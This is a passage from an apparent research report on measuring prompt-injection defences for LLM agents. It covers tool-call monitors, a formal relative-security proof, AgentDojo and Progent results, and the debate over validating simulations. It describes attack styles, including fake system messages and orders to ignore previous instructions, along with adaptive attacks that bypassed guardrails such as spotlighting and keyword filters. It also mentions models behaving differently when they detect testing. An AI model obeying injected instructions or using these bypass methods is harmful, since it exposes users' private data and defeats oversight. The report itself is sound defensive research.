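which is the chance that the model proposes a harmful call missing from the list. This bound depends on the model again. An agent that always obeys removes uncertainty about whether the model will propose the listed calls, but it gives no information about the others.

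*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* shows how much the choice of attack variants can affect simulated results. The simple and improved argument checks did equally well against an attacker who always used the same form of the harmful call. Against an attacker who tried different forms in up to 25 attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) was 85% for the simple checks and 31% for the improved ones. The strictest monitor allowed one of the 33 variants in the attack library, but variants outside the library might also get through.

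Testing can cover every proposal when there are few of them. If an agent has 12 tools and the monitor checks only the tool's name, a program can try all 12. When arguments contain free text, there are too many possible calls to try, so the experimenter needs a proof based on the monitor's code.

Even a complete proof covers only the harms in its definition. In Yin's tests on AgentDojo's travel tasks, the strictest gates stopped every attack that required a tool call. The gates monitor tool calls and do not control what the agent tells the user. Attacks that only needed the agent to write certain text in its answer succeeded 23 times without a defence and 19 to 23 times with the various gates.

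### A machine-checked proof

Dongol proves a property of this kind in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The agent in the proof follows a fixed plan, written from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. A language model performs steps such as summarising an email, and it may obey an instruction in the email by making a call that is not in the plan.

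Banning all disclosure of private data would be too strict, because a calendar assistant has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The attacker learns something if two different private values lead to different observations after the same attacker input. Let $L_{\text{agent}}$ be the set of pairs of private values that the attacker can tell apart in this way, using any input, and let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the same set for the reference agent. In essence, the agent is relatively secure if

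$$L_{\text{agent}} \subseteq L_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this fetch is a new leak. A fence prevents the leak by revoking the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text.

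Dongol's fence theorem generalises this example. It assumes that, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injected instruction could call. The agent is then relatively secure for every plan and every model behaviour in the threat model. The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. They differ only when the model makes an injected call. The monitor denies that call without any effect that the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait. Both agents therefore send the attacker the same messages in the same order.

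The phrase "every model behaviour in the threat model" has important limits.

- Each injection is a single call, not a longer program.
- The times at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. A model that decides when to obey after seeing a denial or a secret is outside the theorem, although real models often react to denials.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.
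- A tool cannot return data that depends on the call, so a search engine run by the attacker is excluded.

The proof also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, such as the email agent in this report's running example, because they have no plan to give to a reference agent. Applying the theorem to the email agent would require redesigning it.

A proof can reveal weaknesses that an attack list would miss. In one of Dongol's 25 small examples, the user must approve the exact text of each message. An injected call can go out only if the private data equals the approved reply, so the attacker receives the same text either way. But the injected copy arrives earlier, so an attacker who times the messages learns whether the two texts are equal. A scorer that checks only message contents would not detect this leak.

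Relative security also differs from a low attack success rate (ASR). If an injected instruction makes the calendar assistant reveal the user's availability, a benchmark may count this as a successful attack. It does not violate relative security under Dongol's definition, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. A monitor that denies every call is relatively secure but useless, so the experimenter has to measure task completion separately.

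Dongol used an AI coding assistant to help generate about 31,600 lines of theorems and proofs. Isabelle checked every proof, so an undetected logical gap is unlikely. People still have to decide whether the definitions describe a real agent.

### Why guardrail claims need a real model

The same method cannot prove that a guardrail works on every model. No matter how spotlighting marks untrusted text, some possible model would ignore the marks and follow the instructions in that text. Dongol can prove spotlighting secure only by assuming that the model won't follow instructions in marked text, which is what an experimenter wants to test.

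In the formula for harmful calls, a monitor sets $m$ but a guardrail changes the probabilities $P$, so ranking two guardrails means comparing two unknown sets of probabilities. A guardrail can also have opposite effects on different models, as with the delimiters that lowered one agent's ASR and raised another's. The order of the tools can change the result too. The two published comparisons of simulators with real models found large errors for guardrails.

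Two monitors are easier to rank without a model if one denies every harmful call that the other denies, plus some more. That monitor will have the lower ASR against any fixed sequence of proposals. If each monitor denies some harmful calls that the other allows, the ranking depends on which calls the model proposes. For example, a monitor that misses password changes is better than one that misses payments only if the agent is less likely to make harmful password changes than harmful payments.

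An absolute attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the mix of attacks. Yin's undefended DeepSeek agent had an ASR of 4.3% on the banking tasks, averaged over four attack styles with 144 cases each.

| Attack style in AgentDojo | ASR |
|---|---|
| A direct request | 13.2% |
| A fake system message | 3.5% |
| The wording from InjecAgent | 0.7% |
| An order to ignore previous instructions | 0.0% |

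The benchmark would have reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.2% with only direct requests, and zero with only orders to ignore previous instructions. Nobody knows what mix of attacks a deployed agent will face, so even live runs measure the ASR for the tested attacks, not the rate at which real attackers will succeed. The model may also behave differently than in deployment if it detects that it is being tested.

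### An open-weight substitute for a hosted model

Experimenters can repeat runs exactly on an open-weight model, but that model may respond differently from the hosted one they care about. Progent's developers used GPT-4o, a hosted model, as the agent and to write the monitor's rules. Narisetty and colleagues replaced it in both roles with the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, which they tested on 24 user tasks from three of AgentDojo's four suites.

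| Test of Progent | ASR without Progent | ASR with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Original, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Substitute, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% |

Progent lowered the attack success rate about 40-fold in one test and sixfold in the other. The tests used different tasks as well as different models, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap. The substitute model's results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points for the 4.2% figure. This suggests the results were repeatable, but it doesn't show how close they were to GPT-4o's.

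A weak substitute model can make an agent look safe by failing to carry out the attack. On the workspace tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 0% even without Progent, so those tasks could not measure the defence's effect. In one case, the user asked about appointments, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward a security code. The model read the entry but only listed the appointments. It could achieve three of the six attack goals in this suite when asked directly, so lack of ability explains only some of the failures. A more capable model might complete more of the attacks or be better at recognising them, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

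The share of user tasks completed also fell with Progent, from 45.2% to 27.1%. This drop may partly reflect the 7B model's poor rules, and it might be smaller if a stronger model wrote them. Because a model writes Progent's rules, changing the model can change the monitor's decisions as well as the agent's proposals.

An open-weight model is useful for finding attacks and monitor faults. If it gets a harmful call past the monitor in simulation, the experimenter can send the same call through the deployed monitor to see whether it gets through there too. The open-weight model's attack success rate (ASR) is a usable estimate of the hosted model's only if the two models agree on a sample of the same cases.

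### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed benchmark gives the average success rate of attacks that someone chose in advance. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and looks for the attack that works best against it. If $p(a,d)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$, the two quantities are

$$\text{fixed test: }\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(a_i,d)\qquad\qquad \text{adaptive attacker: }\max_{a\in A}p(a,d)$$

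where $A$ contains everything the attacker could write. Any attack that the experimenter finds gives a lower limit for the maximum. Failing to find one does not give an upper limit, because a better search might succeed.

The gap between the two quantities can be large. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed the twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defences mentioned earlier, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting and the sandwich defence, and human attackers reached 100%. These defences all relied on the behaviour of a model, so the results do not show that deterministic monitors would fail in the same way.

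A behavioural simulator cannot reproduce an attacker's search for text that gets past a guardrail. The simulator's formula takes an attack strength instead of text, so the attacker can discover only what the formula already assumes. Replaying recorded responses doesn't work either, because the model never reads the new attack. Some attacks also need access to the model's weights, which let the attacker calculate how each change to the text affects the output. Researchers can run these attacks on an open-weight model, but usually not on a hosted one.

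Surviving an adaptive test is convincing evidence for a defense only if the attacks are strong. *The Same Zero* reports a seven-round test in which attackers rewrote their text after each failure. The attack success rate rose to 83.3% for the keyword filter and 30.0% for the sandbox, but stayed at 0% for the confirmation gate and the prompt warning. The model still proposed a high-risk call in 83.3% of cases with the gate, but the gate blocked these calls because they had not been confirmed. The warning's result depended on how this model reacted to these particular attacks. Yin predicts that a stronger attack will break the warning, but this test did not show that.

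Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent that described the harmful action as routine and already authorised, hoping that the model writing the rules would permit it. The average attack success rate fell from 4.2% with the standard attack to 2.6%, probably because the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker would use whichever attack worked better on each of the three suites, which would have given an average of about 4.8%. They did not test attacks that reach their goal entirely through permitted actions, which seem the most promising way around a correct monitor.

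Attackers can succeed more often by trying repeatedly, even if they never find a perfect attack. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success in every case, the rate after a hundred would have been 99%. The actual rate was lower presumably because some cases were much harder than others or the attempts were related.

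### The dispute over validating simulations

Researchers in other fields have long disagreed about whether simulations can be validated. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors considered validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others held that models could only be shown to be invalid.

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that verifying or validating a model of a natural system is impossible. Natural systems are never closed, so influences outside the model can always affect them. Different models can also produce the same result, so agreement with observations confirms a model only partially, and concluding from that agreement that the model is true would be a logical fallacy.

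One simulator of the email agent might give every attack email a 30% chance of success, while another gives half the emails a 60% chance and the rest none. Both predict a single-attempt ASR of 30%, so getting 30% in live runs doesn't favor either simulator, even though their predictions for ten attempts differ widely. The deployed agent can also change, because its provider can update the model and its owner can add tools.

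Sargent's definition of validation avoids part of this objection because it requires a simulation to be accurate enough for a stated purpose and domain, not to be true. Both email simulators are accurate enough to estimate the success rate of a single attempt, but at most one is accurate enough to estimate it for ten attempts. The objection does not apply to what Sargent calls "verification", which concerns only the program.

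The two positions are closer than their wording suggests. Oreskes and colleagues accept that models can be evaluated in relative terms, and they see the main value of models as heuristic, helping researchers decide what to investigate. A parameter sweep helps in this way when it shows how strong a guardrail would need to be, because an experimenter can then measure the guardrail's strength on a real model.

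Defining a simulator's purpose and domain is harder in security than in the earth sciences because an attacker can look for emails unlike any in the validation set. A simulator that passes tests on 100 known attacks may predict a model's response to similar attacks accurately enough, but still be useless for predicting what happens when someone writes an attack to defeat the defence.
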